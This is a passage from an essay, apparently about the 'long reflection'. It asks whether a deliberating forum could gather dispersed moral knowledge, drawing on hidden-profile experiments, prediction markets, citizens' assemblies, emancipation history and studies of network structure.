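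Principles may have played a larger part in the commission's work than Toulmin suggests, however. The National Academies' *Public Moral Discourse* points out that the commission also developed the general moral principles of respect for persons, beneficence and justice in its Belmont Report. The philosopher Tom Beauchamp, who helped to draft that report and defends starting from principles, writes that the commission struggled with them for years. Its members could evidently agree on some principles, even if they disagreed about how to justify them. That would make the forum's task easier, but it would weaken the argument that agreement comes entirely from judgement about cases.

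The commission also had only eleven members, all American professionals in the 1970s, who might have agreed because they shared a culture. Reason's *Uncommon Morality* reports the philosopher Tristram Engelhardt's complaint that bioethicists claim a consensus where there is only disarray, and suggests that national commissions reach agreement partly because their sponsors choose the members carefully. The commission included no young children, so adults had to judge on their behalf.

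Toulmin's history of Roman law suggests that this would become a bigger problem as a forum grew. Early Rome was a small city with shared ideas of fairness, and people trusted its priests to settle disputes case by case without giving reasons. As the city expanded, it needed more judges, and people trusted the new ones less. Law schools needed something to teach, officials needed procedures, and the Romans had to reconcile their own law with the customs of the peoples they ruled. Rules multiplied for all these reasons. A forum for 10 billion people would resemble the empire far more than the early city.

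The type of question also matters. The Institute of Medicine's *The Value of Consensus* (1995) calls the wish for complete moral consensus utopian, and says that people with different moral outlooks often agree only where those outlooks overlap. That overlap was enough for a commission writing guidelines for researchers, but it would not be enough for a forum choosing between a galaxy whose inhabitants love art and one full of simple pleasure. Casuistry also needs clear cases to start from, and nobody has any for conscious AI systems that can copy themselves.

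### Does it matter what morality is?

How strong the objection is depends on metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. Moral realists think there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone believes. Some of them share MacAskill's 2018 view that people can discover these truths by reasoning alone. If that view is right, dispersed experience would matter mainly for applying them.

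Even on that view, people may need certain experiences to understand the principles. Someone who had never felt pain could hardly grasp the claim that pain is bad, however well she followed the argument. Almost everyone has felt pain, so this example poses no problem for a forum. But if the best thing in life were a state that only a few monks had reached, a forum without those monks might never consider the right principle.

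Other realists think people learn moral truths partly through experience, roughly as scientists learn about nature. On this view, a forum that fails to hear some people would be missing the evidence of their experiences. It could make serious mistakes, but the truth would still be there for a later inquiry to find. McDowell's position is more troubling for a forum, because he thinks people can see what a situation requires, but only from within a practice that has trained them to see it. If he is right, members who stepped back from every way of life to be neutral would lose the ability the forum needs.

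Constructivists think moral truths are whatever people would accept from a suitable standpoint or through a suitable procedure. Kantian constructivists often start from what any rational agent must accept. If they are right, a forum loses little by ignoring the details of particular lives. Other constructivists start from what particular people already value, so those values are part of the subject matter of ethics. On their view, a forum that misunderstood a community's values would be wrong about what is good for that community.

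A third group might say that only actual agreement among the people affected can make a rule right. No forum could then discover the answer in advance, because there would be no answer until people had agreed. But this view could also favour a forum, since one in which everyone took part and had a real chance to refuse might produce the agreement that makes a rule right.

Expressivists think that moral claims express attitudes, such as disapproval or acceptance of a norm, and do not describe independent moral facts. On this view there are no such facts for a forum to miss, so the objection has to change. The forum could still miss experiences that would have changed its members' attitudes. A person who approved of a war might stop approving after a year with its refugees. Expressivists can also learn from other people's moral views. Sliwa quotes the expressivist Allan Gibbard, who thinks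 that if someone else finds a norm credible under the right conditions, this counts in favour of accepting it.

Expressivism changes what a consensus would mean. A realist can treat lasting agreement as a sign that people have found a moral fact. For an expressivist, agreement after 10,000 years could show only that everyone had come to share an attitude, perhaps because they had all spent so long in the same debate. People who lived outside the debate would then be especially valuable, since their attitudes would have developed independently.

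A forum would have to start gathering evidence before it knew which of these views was true. If it carefully collected people's experiences and ethics turned out to be like mathematics, it would have wasted some effort. With thousands of years available, that is a much smaller risk than ignoring experiences that turn out to be evidence, because the people who had them might be dead and their ways of life gone by the time anyone noticed.

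## Do deliberating groups pool what their members know?

The 11 members of the National Commission could hear each other out, but MacAskill's 2018 picture of the long reflection has 10 billion participants. Ten thousand years contain about 316 billion seconds, so if everyone addressed one forum in turn without breaks, each person would get about 32 seconds, and hearing every speech would take the full 10,000 years.

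Smaller forums meeting at the same time would remove the queue, but they would have to send each other summaries. Suppose people meet in groups of ten, each group sends a delegate to a second round of groups of ten, and so on. In the tenth round, a single group would represent everyone, and a remark from the first round would have to be included in nine summaries to reach it. If each delegate had a 90% chance of passing the remark on, it would arrive 39% of the time. With a 50% chance, it would arrive about once in 500 times.

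Those percentages are only illustrations, and a view that millions of groups reported would almost certainly get through. The remarks most likely to be lost are those that few people could make. If moral knowledge is dispersed, a forum needs to keep most of these remarks, so it matters whether groups tend to drop what only one member knows. Psychologists have studied this since the 1980s, mostly in groups small enough to fit around a table.

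### What is a hidden profile?

Suppose three people must choose between two plans, A and B, for looking after the old people in their town. All three know the same three points in favour of B. Each also knows two points in favour of A that neither of the others knows. Each person counts three points for B and two for A, so each prefers B. But together they know six points for A and three for B, so if the points matter equally, A is the better plan.

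Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because the best answer appears only if members share the facts that each holds alone. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* (Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert, 2018) gives a similar example in which each option also has drawbacks, and everyone knows all the drawbacks of the better one.

A vote would not help the three people, because they would all choose B. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* describes a criminal case with the same structure. Three people all know the same two incriminating facts, and each knows a different fact that points to innocence. All three would vote to convict, and giving more weight to the most confident voter would not change the result. If they laid out their evidence, they would find three facts for acquittal and two against. Discussion can therefore lead a group to the better-supported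 answer when a vote would not, provided that people mention what they know.

The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus had a simple reason to doubt that they would. The more people know a fact, the more chances it has to come up. If each member who knows a fact has a probability *p* of mentioning it, and *n* members know it, the probability that somebody mentions it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

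With *p* = 0.3, a fact known to all four members of a group comes up 76% of the time, and a fact known to one member comes up 30% of the time. In the town's case, each point for B has a 66% chance of coming up. On average, the discussion would include 2.0 points for B and 1.8 for A, so A's lead of six to three would disappear even if nobody hid anything or argued unfairly.

Adding members makes the imbalance worse. In a group of 20, a fact everyone knows is almost certain to come up, while a fact only one person knows still has at most a 30% chance, and probably less, because that person must compete with 19 others for time to speak.

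Stasser and Titus expected a second bias. People remember facts that support the option they already prefer, and they feel they ought to argue for it. In a hidden profile, most members start out preferring the wrong option, so both biases work against the right one.

### How did groups do in experiments?

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked students to imagine they were a political caucus choosing among three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and his rivals had four each. All three had four bad points, and their other points were neutral. In some four-person groups, every member read everything. In the others, every member read all of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, and no two members read the same two. The experimenters also divided the bad points of one or both rivals among the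 members. Together, the members of each group still had the complete profiles.

Candidate A was chosen by 83% of the 18 groups whose members had read everything, but by only 18% of the 38 groups with scattered information. When each member had read all of candidate B's good points but fewer than half of his bad ones, discussion increased B's support from 61% of members to 75%. The experimenters had told everyone beforehand that other members might have information they lacked. Each of the seven groups with scattered information that chose A had started with at least two members who preferred him.

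Many other experiments have had similar results. In a 2012 meta-analysis, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. A later study of group decisions, *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, reports their finding that groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information. It adds that larger groups usually talk for longer, but they spend more of the discussion on what everyone knows and don't necessarily bring out more of what only one person knows.

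A perfect written record would help a deliberating forum less than it seems, though a defender of the long reflection could object that the students had to hand back their notes before the discussion and rely on memory. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people some information about job candidates and then had them read the record of a discussion in which a group had exchanged all the facts. Those whose initial information was misleading still seldom found the best candidate. They tended to judge the new facts by whether they fitted the choice they already favoured.

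Repetition also misleads people who are working alone. Fiedler and colleagues played participants descriptions of applicants for a room in a shared flat. Applicant D had six good points and two bad ones, and applicant B had three of each. Without repetitions, listeners rated D at about 60 out of 100 and B at about 46. When the recording repeated B's good points and D's bad ones, listeners rated the two almost equally, and a group warned to ignore repetitions put B ahead by five points. In a second experiment D kept the lead, but it was less than half as large as without repetitions. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that people can't simply decide not to learn from something they hear twice. A forum's summaries would repeat common opinions far more often than rare ones, so readers might overrate the common ones even if they knew why they kept seeing them.

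The long reflection's length is a better defence. The students had one meeting, whereas a forum could return to a question many times. If a fact had a 30% chance of coming up at each meeting, and the meetings were independent, it would have a 97% chance of coming up at least once in ten. But a group that thinks it has found the answer may not meet again. The person who knows the fact will also die within a few decades, so she can mention it during only a small part of the 10,000 years.

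### Can a forum do anything about it?

Groups seem to decide better when their members start out disagreeing. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 three-person groups to choose among four job candidates. Groups whose members all initially preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one, while groups that began with disagreement did better, even when no member had initially preferred the right candidate. Stasser and Titus expected the same result in 1985 but did not find it, so the benefit may depend on the task. A forum of 10 billion people would start with plenty of disagreement, but it could lose this advantage if centuries of debate produced a majority view and new members grew up with it.

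Groups can also assign someone to argue against the favoured option. According to *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups that used a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed the question freely, but they had more personal conflict, which might make the decision harder to carry out. Similar experiments suggest that the benefit shrinks as the hidden profile gets stronger. A devil's advocate can ask for facts against the majority's choice, but someone who holds such a fact still has to recognize that it matters.

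These methods are useful only if they bring out facts that one member knows and the others don't. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had three-person groups work out which of two professors was the nominee for a teaching award. The quality of their decisions depended on how much they discussed facts that only one member had known. Going over the shared facts again made no difference, which suggests that more debate alone is not enough.

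How a group understands its task may also affect how well it pools information. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* describes an experiment by Stasser and Dennis Stewart in which students read a murder mystery. Some groups believed they had enough clues to solve it, and others believed they could only judge who was most likely to be guilty. When some clues were not given to every member, the groups that believed they could solve the mystery did better. Jarrett (2009), summarizing a meta-analysis of 72 studies and 4,795 groups, likewise reports that groups perform better on problems with a correct answer than when they are looking for a consensus.

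Participants in a long reflection who believed in moral truth might therefore search harder for missing evidence than participants who were only trying to agree. But the murder case the students discussed had a culprit, and a clue could show everyone who it was. Believing that a moral question has a correct answer would not provide evidence that reveals it. Stasser and Titus called candidate A the best only in the sense that most of the information available to the group supported him, and they had asked other students beforehand which qualities were desirable. A forum trying to find out what is desirable could not judge its own performance this way.

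### Would people reveal more by betting?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks deliberating groups have problems beyond members forgetting to mention what they know. *Deliberating Groups versus Prediction Markets (or Hayek's Challenge to Habermas)* (Sunstein, 2006) contrasts Hayek's view of dispersed knowledge with the hopes that the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas and others have placed in public discussion. Habermas held that laws are legitimate if free and equal citizens could accept them after an open exchange of reasons. Sunstein argues that such citizens could still talk each other into serious mistakes.

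Members may keep quiet out of deference. If the first two speakers at a meeting favour a plan, a third who has doubts may decide that they probably know something she doesn't, and agree. The fourth then hears three people in favour, although only two have given an independent opinion. Economists call this a cascade. Members may also stay silent because they expect disapproval, even when they are confident that they are right. Sunstein, in *Group Judgments*, cites the inquiry into the 2003 loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, which found that dissenting opinions had difficulty rising through NASA's hierarchy.

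Discussion can also push people towards extremes. In 2005, Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie had residents of two Colorado cities discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups. The groups from liberal Boulder mostly became more liberal, and those from conservative Colorado Springs mostly became more conservative. Members of each group also agreed with each other more than before. These were partly questions of value, so the experiment is more relevant to a long reflection than most. A forum that let people sort themselves into like-minded groups before sending up summaries would collect stronger opinions than people started with and fewer of their doubts.

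Sunstein recommends prediction markets, in which people buy and sell contracts that pay out if some event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 70 cents, traders are treating the event as about 70% likely. Anyone who has better information can make money by trading on it, usually anonymously. This gives people a reason to use what they know, and the price spreads their information, as in Hayek's tin market.

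Sprenger, Bolster and Venkateswaran, in *Conditional Prediction Markets as Corporate Decision Support Systems*, compared prediction markets with group discussion in 2007. They divided 96 students into 12 small markets and 12 discussion groups, each with four members, and asked them to predict how five unreleased mobile phones would divide the college market. The markets' estimates were off by 2.9 percentage points on average, and the discussion groups' by about twice as much. Estimates also varied much more between discussion groups than between markets. A discussion group tended to do badly when its most influential member had made a poor estimate beforehand, while the average accuracy of its members made no clear difference. The traders were also biased and traded their favourite phones too often, but other traders could profit by correcting these biases.

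The markets had an advantage, however, because every phone's price started at $20, which stood for a 20% share, and the true shares were fairly close to that. Guessing 20% for all five phones would have been off by only 4.9 points, so the starting price alone could have kept a market from going far wrong. The traders improved on that guess, but on these figures the discussion groups did not. The true shares were estimates from a survey of 134 people, because some of the phones were not yet on sale. Everyone also received the same information about the phones, so the experiment tested how groups combine judgements rather than whether they uncover facts that only one person knows.

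A market might not solve a hidden profile either. In the criminal case, all three people would bet on guilt, and the price would show that they agreed but not why. One of them might work out that the others had different evidence, but the price would not make anyone disclose that evidence.

The greater problem for a long reflection is that somebody has to settle the bets. Sales figures can settle a contract on a phone's market share, but no data will ever show whether a galaxy of art is better than a galaxy of simple pleasure. If organizers paid according to the forum's eventual verdict, traders would bet on what they expected the forum to say, even if they thought it would be wrong.

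Betting could still help with factual questions that affect moral choices, such as whether a proposed law would reduce poverty. Hanson has proposed that societies vote on values and bet on beliefs, which leaves the values to discussion. In *Group Judgments*, Sunstein sets disputed values aside for most of his argument but expects deliberation to fail on them too, since deference and fear of disapproval affect every kind of question. This is plausible, but it doesn't make markets a substitute for discussing values, and Sunstein says he wants to improve deliberation rather than abandon it. He suggests, among other things, having members state their views anonymously before discussion begins, which a forum could easily adopt.

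### Do diverse groups find better answers?

The political theorist Hélène Landemore is much more hopeful about large groups. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she argues that including more people in a decision usually makes it wiser, because it brings in more ways of thinking about the problem. She gives the example of residents of New Haven, Connecticut, who wanted to stop muggings on a bridge. Someone suggested posting a police car, others thought of better lighting, and the discussion eventually led to solar-powered lamps, without anyone having to know the whole solution at the start.

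She relies partly on a theorem that the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. They imagine people searching a set of possible solutions for the best one. One person improves a solution until she gets stuck, then hands it to someone else, who may see an improvement she missed. Hong and Page assume that nobody can always find the best solution alone, but that somebody in the population can improve any inferior one. They conclude that if the population is large enough, a sufficiently large group of people chosen at random will almost certainly do better than an equally large group of the best individual performers. The best performers tend to think alike, so they get stuck in the same places.

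In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson gave a counterexample to the original statement of the theorem and argued that the corrected version is trivial. In the proof, the population is so large that the group of best performers consists of copies of a single best person. The random group is large enough to include, for every sticking point, somebody who can get past it. On her account, the random group's better performance is unsurprising, and nothing about real committees follows from the mathematics, because in real committees experts differ and some members may make a solution worse.

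Landemore's general idea could hold without the theorem. The bridge story is easy to believe, and hidden-profile experiments also show that a group may need what its least prominent member knows. But in those experiments that member may never mention it, whereas Hong and Page assume that improvements always reach the group.

The theorem also assumes that everybody values the solutions the same way. The residents of New Haven all wanted fewer muggings, so they could recognize a better plan when they heard one. In a long reflection, people would disagree about what counts as an improvement. A monk and a hedonist might each change the group's plan in ways the other thought made it worse, and this could go on forever. Diversity might still help them by raising arguments and experiences that neither had considered, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they would reach the best answer.

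### How have citizens' assemblies handled moral questions?

Citizens' assemblies are closer to a long reflection than groups of students choosing phones are. Organizers usually select members at random, adjusting for things such as age and region, then give them time, expert witnesses and trained moderators. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a judge spent five weekends on abortion in 2016 and 2017. Members heard from lawyers and doctors, and listened to recordings of six women describing their experiences. Of the members who voted, 64% recommended making abortion lawful for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. In the 2018 referendum, 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban.

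The assembly showed that ordinary people can discuss a divisive moral question in an orderly way, and that organizers can bring in the kind of testimony Woollard thinks matters. The referendum suggests that the assembly members' views had not moved far from the public's. The result doesn't show that either group was right, and an opponent of abortion would say that both made the same mistake.

In France, a convention of 184 citizens discussed assisted dying from December 2022 to April 2023. About three quarters favoured allowing it in some form, but the convention's report also set out the dissenters' reasons. This is a useful precedent for anyone worried about what summaries leave out, because later participants who can read the minority's reasons along with the verdict have a chance to notice if the minority knew something important.

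Good organization may also prevent the movement towards extremes that Sunstein and his colleagues saw in Colorado. The political scientist James Fishkin runs deliberative polls, which survey a random sample of people before and after they discuss an issue with balanced briefing papers and moderators. In 2019, he and his colleagues brought roughly 500 American voters to Texas for a long weekend. Republicans and Democrats moved closer on most of the proposals where they had been furthest apart. This is compatible with the Colorado result, because the groups there were unmoderated and politically uniform.

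But neither the assemblies nor the polls test directly whether people pool what they know. Stasser and Titus had given each such fact to one particular student, so they could check whether it came up. Nobody knows what the Irish members could have said and didn't. Participants in deliberative polls often learn a good deal about an issue, but much of this comes from the briefing papers, which cover what the organizers already thought was important.

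Random selection also works better for common opinions than for rare experiences. An assembly of 1,000 people drawn from 10 billion would estimate quite accurately how many people hold a popular view. But if one person in a million had learned something important from the way they have lived, there would be 10,000 such people, and the chance that the assembly included even one would be about 0.1%. Organizers could invite some of them as witnesses, as the Irish assembly did with the six women, but they would first have to realize that these people had something to tell.

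### Does discussion favour people who are good at it?

Even people who take part in a deliberation may not get their knowledge across. The political economist Mark Pennington has used Hayek's work to argue that deliberative democracy relies too much on speech. In *Hayekian Political Economy and the Limits of Deliberative Democracy* (2003), he maintains that markets let people communicate more than they can put into words. A person who keeps going back to one care home and avoids another conveys something about both, even if she would struggle to speak at a public meeting. In his book *Robust Political Economy* (2011), he adds that demanding explicit reasons tends to exclude people who are "less able to engage in the articulate persuasion of majorities".

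In *Robust Deliberative Democracy*, the philosopher Daniel Layman replies to the book by comparing citizens of a deliberative democracy to co-authors. One may write most of a chapter, but the others share in the whole text if they have thought it through and can endorse it. He imagines a citizen who is confused about whether schools should compete for pupils. Someone else gives her clear reasons, and she accepts them although she could not have expressed them herself. Layman thinks she is still an equal. He also thinks that a process dominated by smooth talkers who fool everyone else wouldn't count as deliberative democracy.

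This is a good answer to a complaint about status, but only a partial answer to one about knowledge. Layman's citizen starts out confused and learns from somebody more articulate. A hospice nurse, by contrast, may know that a fluent proposal is wrong but be unable to explain why. She is still a co-author, but the others learn nothing from her and the text is worse as a result.

Layman answers the knowledge problem separately. He defends giving the public the last word on which institutions make policy, not having it deliberate about each policy. A public could agree that everyone should have health care, admit that it doesn't know how to run hospitals, and give people vouchers to spend in a competitive market. He also thinks Hayek's problem concerns how to satisfy a huge variety of changing preferences. He doesn't think debates about what equal respect requires face the same difficulty, since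 they call for a basic grasp of moral concepts and some practical wisdom.

If Layman is right, a forum could settle general principles and leave the details to others, much as Robson's view allows. But he also assumes that the public can recognize the limits of what it knows, and the 1985 experiment gives some reason to doubt this. The students had heard that their information might be incomplete, yet most of the groups that needed to look further chose the wrong candidate. People can more easily admit ignorance about running a hospital, which plainly takes training, than about morality, where most already have opinions that seem complete to them.

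The political scientists Jack Knight and James Johnson defend democracy on similar grounds in *The Priority of Democracy* (2011). Markets, courts and private associations each work well only under certain conditions. A market needs real competition, and the people who profit from a monopoly have no reason to report that competition has ended. Knight and Johnson argue that democratic debate is the best way to decide which institution should handle which problem, and to notice when one has stopped working, because it lets people challenge the arrangement itself. They don't expect the debate to produce a consensus, and think it is enough if people come to understand what they disagree about.

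Their argument suggests a more modest job for a forum in a long reflection. The forum could decide which questions to leave to families, churches, markets or separate societies, and review the results, rather than decide how everyone should live. This would take much less local knowledge than a complete account of the good life. But the forum would still need to hear from people whom an institution had failed, and they may be among the least articulate.

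Pennington also thinks people need to be free to act on their ideas as well as voice them. This objection applies even to a forum where everyone speaks well. In a debate, someone with an unusual idea has to persuade a majority before anything happens, and they have to judge it from a description. If she can act on it with a few willing partners, other people can see how it turns out. In 1967, Cicely Saunders opened St Christopher's Hospice in London, where staff combined pain control with attention to the patient's family and fears. Saunders was a persuasive writer and speaker, but doctors and nurses could also visit the hospice, work there and take its methods home, including parts that nobody had written down.

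Layman could accept this too, since a deliberating public can decide to leave people free to open hospices. The remaining disagreement is about whether newcomers should need a forum's approval before they try something. If they do, the forum has to judge the idea before it has been tried, when it knows least about it. Without that requirement, the forum will sometimes learn of a harmful idea only after somebody has suffered from it.

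## Can communities learn what is right by living differently?

Doctors who visited Cicely Saunders's hospice could learn more than they would have from a proposal for one. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that because nobody knows the complete truth about how to live, people should be free to try different "experiments of living" as long as they do not injure others. An experiment in living, as later writers call it, is a way of life that some people try in practice and others can learn from by observing the results. If Mill was right, some of the knowledge a long reflection needs doesn't exist yet, so even a forum that listened perfectly to all 10 billion people would lack it.

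Mill had himself been through such an experiment. His father brought him up on the principles of Jeremy Bentham, who held that pleasures differ only in amount. At 20, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for were achieved. He realized that he would not, and fell into a depression from which Wordsworth's poetry helped him recover. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in a 1991 article that this gave Mill evidence against Bentham. An upbringing based on Bentham's theory had failed by the theory's own standard, happiness, and Mill came to believe that some pleasures are better in kind than others. One young man's depression is weak evidence about the nature of value, and overwork might explain it, since he had started Greek at three. But it is some feedback, and MacAskill said in 2018 that mistaken moral beliefs never receive feedback of this kind.

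### What did emancipation test?

Anderson later applied the idea to the abolition of slavery. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* describes a lecture she opened with the story of John Newton, who wrote "Amazing Grace". Newton had been the captain of a slave ship, and had bought, tortured and killed people. He was deeply religious, but he came to regard this with horror only much later, when abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade. Anderson thinks this took so long because powerful people easily mistake their own interests for what is right. Good arguments against slavery are therefore not enough, because the people who most need to hear them have a motive to find replies.

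Some of those replies were predictions, which nobody could refute by moral argument alone. Slavery's defenders said that freed people would not work unless forced to, that they would attack their former masters, and that the colonies would be ruined. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) recounts how petitions, a boycott of slave-grown sugar and resistance by enslaved people led Britain to abolish the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833. The 1833 law applied to about 800,000 people, and contemporaries called it an experiment.

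When Britain abolished slavery in its colonies, the government tried to placate slaveholders by letting a regulated form of forced labour continue for a time under a new name, according to the Voluntary Action History Society's *Anti-Slavery after Emancipation* (2013). Antigua freed enslaved people outright in 1834, while most of the other colonies kept this arrangement until 1838.

The predicted massacres did not happen. Jamaica's sugar output fell by about half within a decade or so, as many freed people left the plantations to farm their own plots. In Barbados and Antigua, which had little spare land, output held up much better. The planters were wrong that freed people wouldn't work, but abolitionists who had expected them to do the same work for wages were often wrong too.

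Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, compares the aftermath of slavery in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States. In each place, freed people disputed the terms of their work. Their participation changed what others understood by freedom and partly corrected racist beliefs about them. Anderson concludes that they ended up with more freedom than they would have if the a priori moral arguments of many white abolitionists had set the terms. For example, someone might think a worker is free if he can choose his employer, but many freed people also wanted land and control over their own hours.

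A forum could have learned some of this beforehand by asking enslaved people what they wanted. Many in Jamaica already grew their own food on small plots and knew what they would do with more land, though the people in charge had not asked them. But neither the planters nor the people they enslaved could have known in advance how a whole society would work once everyone could refuse plantation labour.

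Observers also disagreed about the results. The essayist Thomas Carlyle complained in 1849 that freed Jamaicans sat eating pumpkins while the sugar went uncut, and he wanted them forced to work. Mill replied that work has no value for its own sake. The two men disagreed about what emancipation was supposed to achieve, so agreeing on every sugar figure would not have settled their dispute. In 1862, Child was still trying, in *The Right Way the Safe Way*, to correct the common idea that the British West Indies had been sinking into ruin since abolition.

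Emancipation is therefore weaker evidence for learning by experiment than it seems. Parliament voted to end slavery before anyone could see the results, so the results can't explain the vote. Industry had also brought influence to people with no money in slavery, who had little to lose by opposing it. And slavery would have been wrong even if sugar exports had fallen to nothing. The experiment refuted factual claims that people had used to defend slavery, and it helped show what a free society should offer. But it covers only one change in moral belief, and one critic of Anderson has objected that she draws very general conclusions from it.

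### Could a forum design the best society in advance?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick contrasts two ways of getting something good. People can design it, by describing it and then building it, or they can filter, by generating many candidates and discarding those that fail some test. Filtering suits people who know little, because they don't need to know what the result will look like. Nozick asks readers to imagine cavemen planning together the best possible society for all time, and suggests that people today are not much better placed to do so.

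Nozick proposes a framework in which people form communities on whatever principles they like, and anyone may leave. A community that people find unbearable loses its members, and other communities can copy what works elsewhere. Some central authority still has to stop communities from attacking each other or holding people against their will. He admits that children are a difficulty, since they can't choose among communities they have never heard of.

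How well a filter works depends on its test and its supply of candidates. Nozick's test is whether people want to stay. He thinks people differ too much for one kind of community to be best for everyone, so he doesn't need the test to pick a single winner. MacAskill hopes society will end up close to the best possible future, so he would need more from the test, since a community can keep its members happy while doing terrible things to animals or outsiders.

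Gerald Gaus, in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), explains why design is difficult. He pictures possible societies as points on a landscape, with similar societies close together and more just societies higher up. If every small improvement led towards the summit, reformers could reach it by making one improvement after another, without knowing where it was.

But social arrangements interact, so the landscape has many separate peaks. Suppose families in a town look after their old people at home. Care homes without pensions might make things worse, because children would move away and their parents couldn't pay. Pensions without care homes might also make things worse, if children took the money as a reason to stop helping and there was nobody to hire. Both together might still be better than what the town has now. A reformer who accepted only immediate improvements would never reach that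 arrangement, so it would help to know what it looked like.

Gaus replies that people can reliably judge only societies similar to their own. The more an arrangement differs from theirs, the more of its institutions will interact in ways nobody has seen. The tyranny in his title is that someone devoted to the ideal may therefore have to pass up a fairly certain improvement close to the status quo, and perhaps make things worse for a while, to pursue a distant arrangement that might not be ideal after all.

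His argument bears on Ord's plan to reflect first and act afterwards, though he was not writing about the long reflection. A galaxy inhabited by digital minds is about as different from existing societies as anything people discuss, and the forum would have to assess it from within those societies. If people instead settled a few places and watched what happened, the next stage would differ less from what they already knew.

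This argument also has limits. People can know that a galaxy full of torture would be bad without visiting it, so distance makes fine comparisons harder but doesn't prevent all judgement. Some steps also can't be tried on a small scale. For example, releasing even one self-replicating machine might be irreversible, so it wouldn't be a cautious experiment.

### How closely linked should the searchers be?

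Some research on networks suggests that communities trying to learn from each other should not all hear about every result at once. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman imagines four medical researchers who must choose between an old treatment they understand well and a new one that is in fact better. They put the chance that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only the last two think it worth testing, and by bad luck each gets a result that has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse.

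If everyone hears both results, even the most optimistic researcher gives up. By Bayes' rule, the odds she gives the new treatment become

(0.66 / 0.34) × (0.4 / 0.6)² ≈ 0.86

which is a probability of 0.46. Everyone now prefers the old treatment, further work on it reveals nothing about the new one, and they never discover their mistake. If she had known only her own result, her probability would still have been about 0.56, and she would have tested the treatment again. With the figures Zollman chose, there is a 16% chance that both tests go wrong like this. The same could happen to a new way of life if the first two communities to try it both had a bad harvest.

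Zollman then simulated larger groups, running each kind of network 10,000 times. Researchers who heard only from their two neighbours in a circle settled on the better treatment more often than researchers who all heard from each other, but took much longer. He also tested every possible network of three to six researchers. Among the networks of six, the proportion of possible links that existed predicted success better than any other common measure, and networks with fewer links tended to succeed more often.

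The advantage of having fewer links depends heavily on how hard the problem is. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with a wider range of figures. In their version of Zollman's model, the better option succeeded 50.1% of the time and the other 50%. When they raised the better option's success rate to 53%, sparse and dense groups of six did equally well. In a group of 100, with the original success rates, fully connected researchers were right 99.12% of the time and took an average of 20 rounds to agree. Researchers connected in a circle were right every time but took 1,977 rounds. They think larger groups or more data are better remedies than fewer links, though they accept that it helps if people keep disagreeing for a while.

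Even with 10 billion people, a long reflection might contain only a few hundred societies. Each might take generations to show what its way of life is like, and the differences between good societies could be hard to measure. Zollman found an advantage for sparse links under such conditions, where numbers are small and data are poor. A civilization that could wait 10,000 years would also care less about speed. But Rosenstock and colleagues warn that real communities can seldom tell which conditions they are in, because they would need to know how much the options differ, which is what they are trying to find out.

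Zollman's model has two options, but in research published in 2007, David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated searchers exploring a complex problem with many possible solutions. The less successful searchers copied the more successful ones. Their paper *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise* reports that networks that spread information quickly did better at first but worse in the long run, because everyone copied the best early solution and stopped looking for others.

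Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, tested this by asking 144 students in Montpellier to invent a remedy for a virtual virus. The students worked in groups of six, and each had 72 attempts at combining three ingredients. Certain combinations unlocked new ingredients along two separate paths, A and B. After three discoveries on either path, a group could make further progress only by combining the two paths.

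In half of the 24 groups, everyone could see what all the others had made after each attempt. In the rest, students worked in three isolated pairs for the first 36 attempts, then took turns briefly visiting other pairs.

| | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Made the third discovery on path A | 50% | 91.7% |
| Made the third discovery on path B | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Made both | 0% | 58.3% |

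The fully connected groups led early on. But students copied successful discoveries so quickly that everyone in these groups followed the same path, and on average their remedies stopped improving after 35 attempts. Isolation did not always preserve variety either. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs had happened to choose the same path.

Success in Derex and Boyd's task required combining two paths, which some problems don't require. They note that an earlier experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found the opposite in a task where people could jump directly from any solution to any other. They also point out that small isolated groups in the real world tend to lose skills. *Divide and conquer*, a later paper by Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), concludes that an intermediate degree of separation is best. *Cultural selection shapes network structure*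 finds that in simulations, better-connected groups become more proficient but keep a smaller variety of skills.

If ethics is a hard problem of this kind, a single worldwide debate has the wrong structure, because everyone would hear the early favourite and most would work on improving it rather than on alternatives. A monastic order and a city of hedonists might each need a century to develop before either had much to offer the other. A forum could still protect their separation during that time, or bring them together afterwards. This research is therefore a stronger objection to a forum that is always in session than to one that meets occasionally.

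None of this evidence shows that separate communities would find moral truths. Every student saw a score after each attempt, and every simulated researcher saw how well a treatment had worked. They could disagree about what to try next, but not about which result was better. Carlyle and Mill had no such measure to settle their disagreement about Jamaica.

### What would tell a community that it had succeeded?

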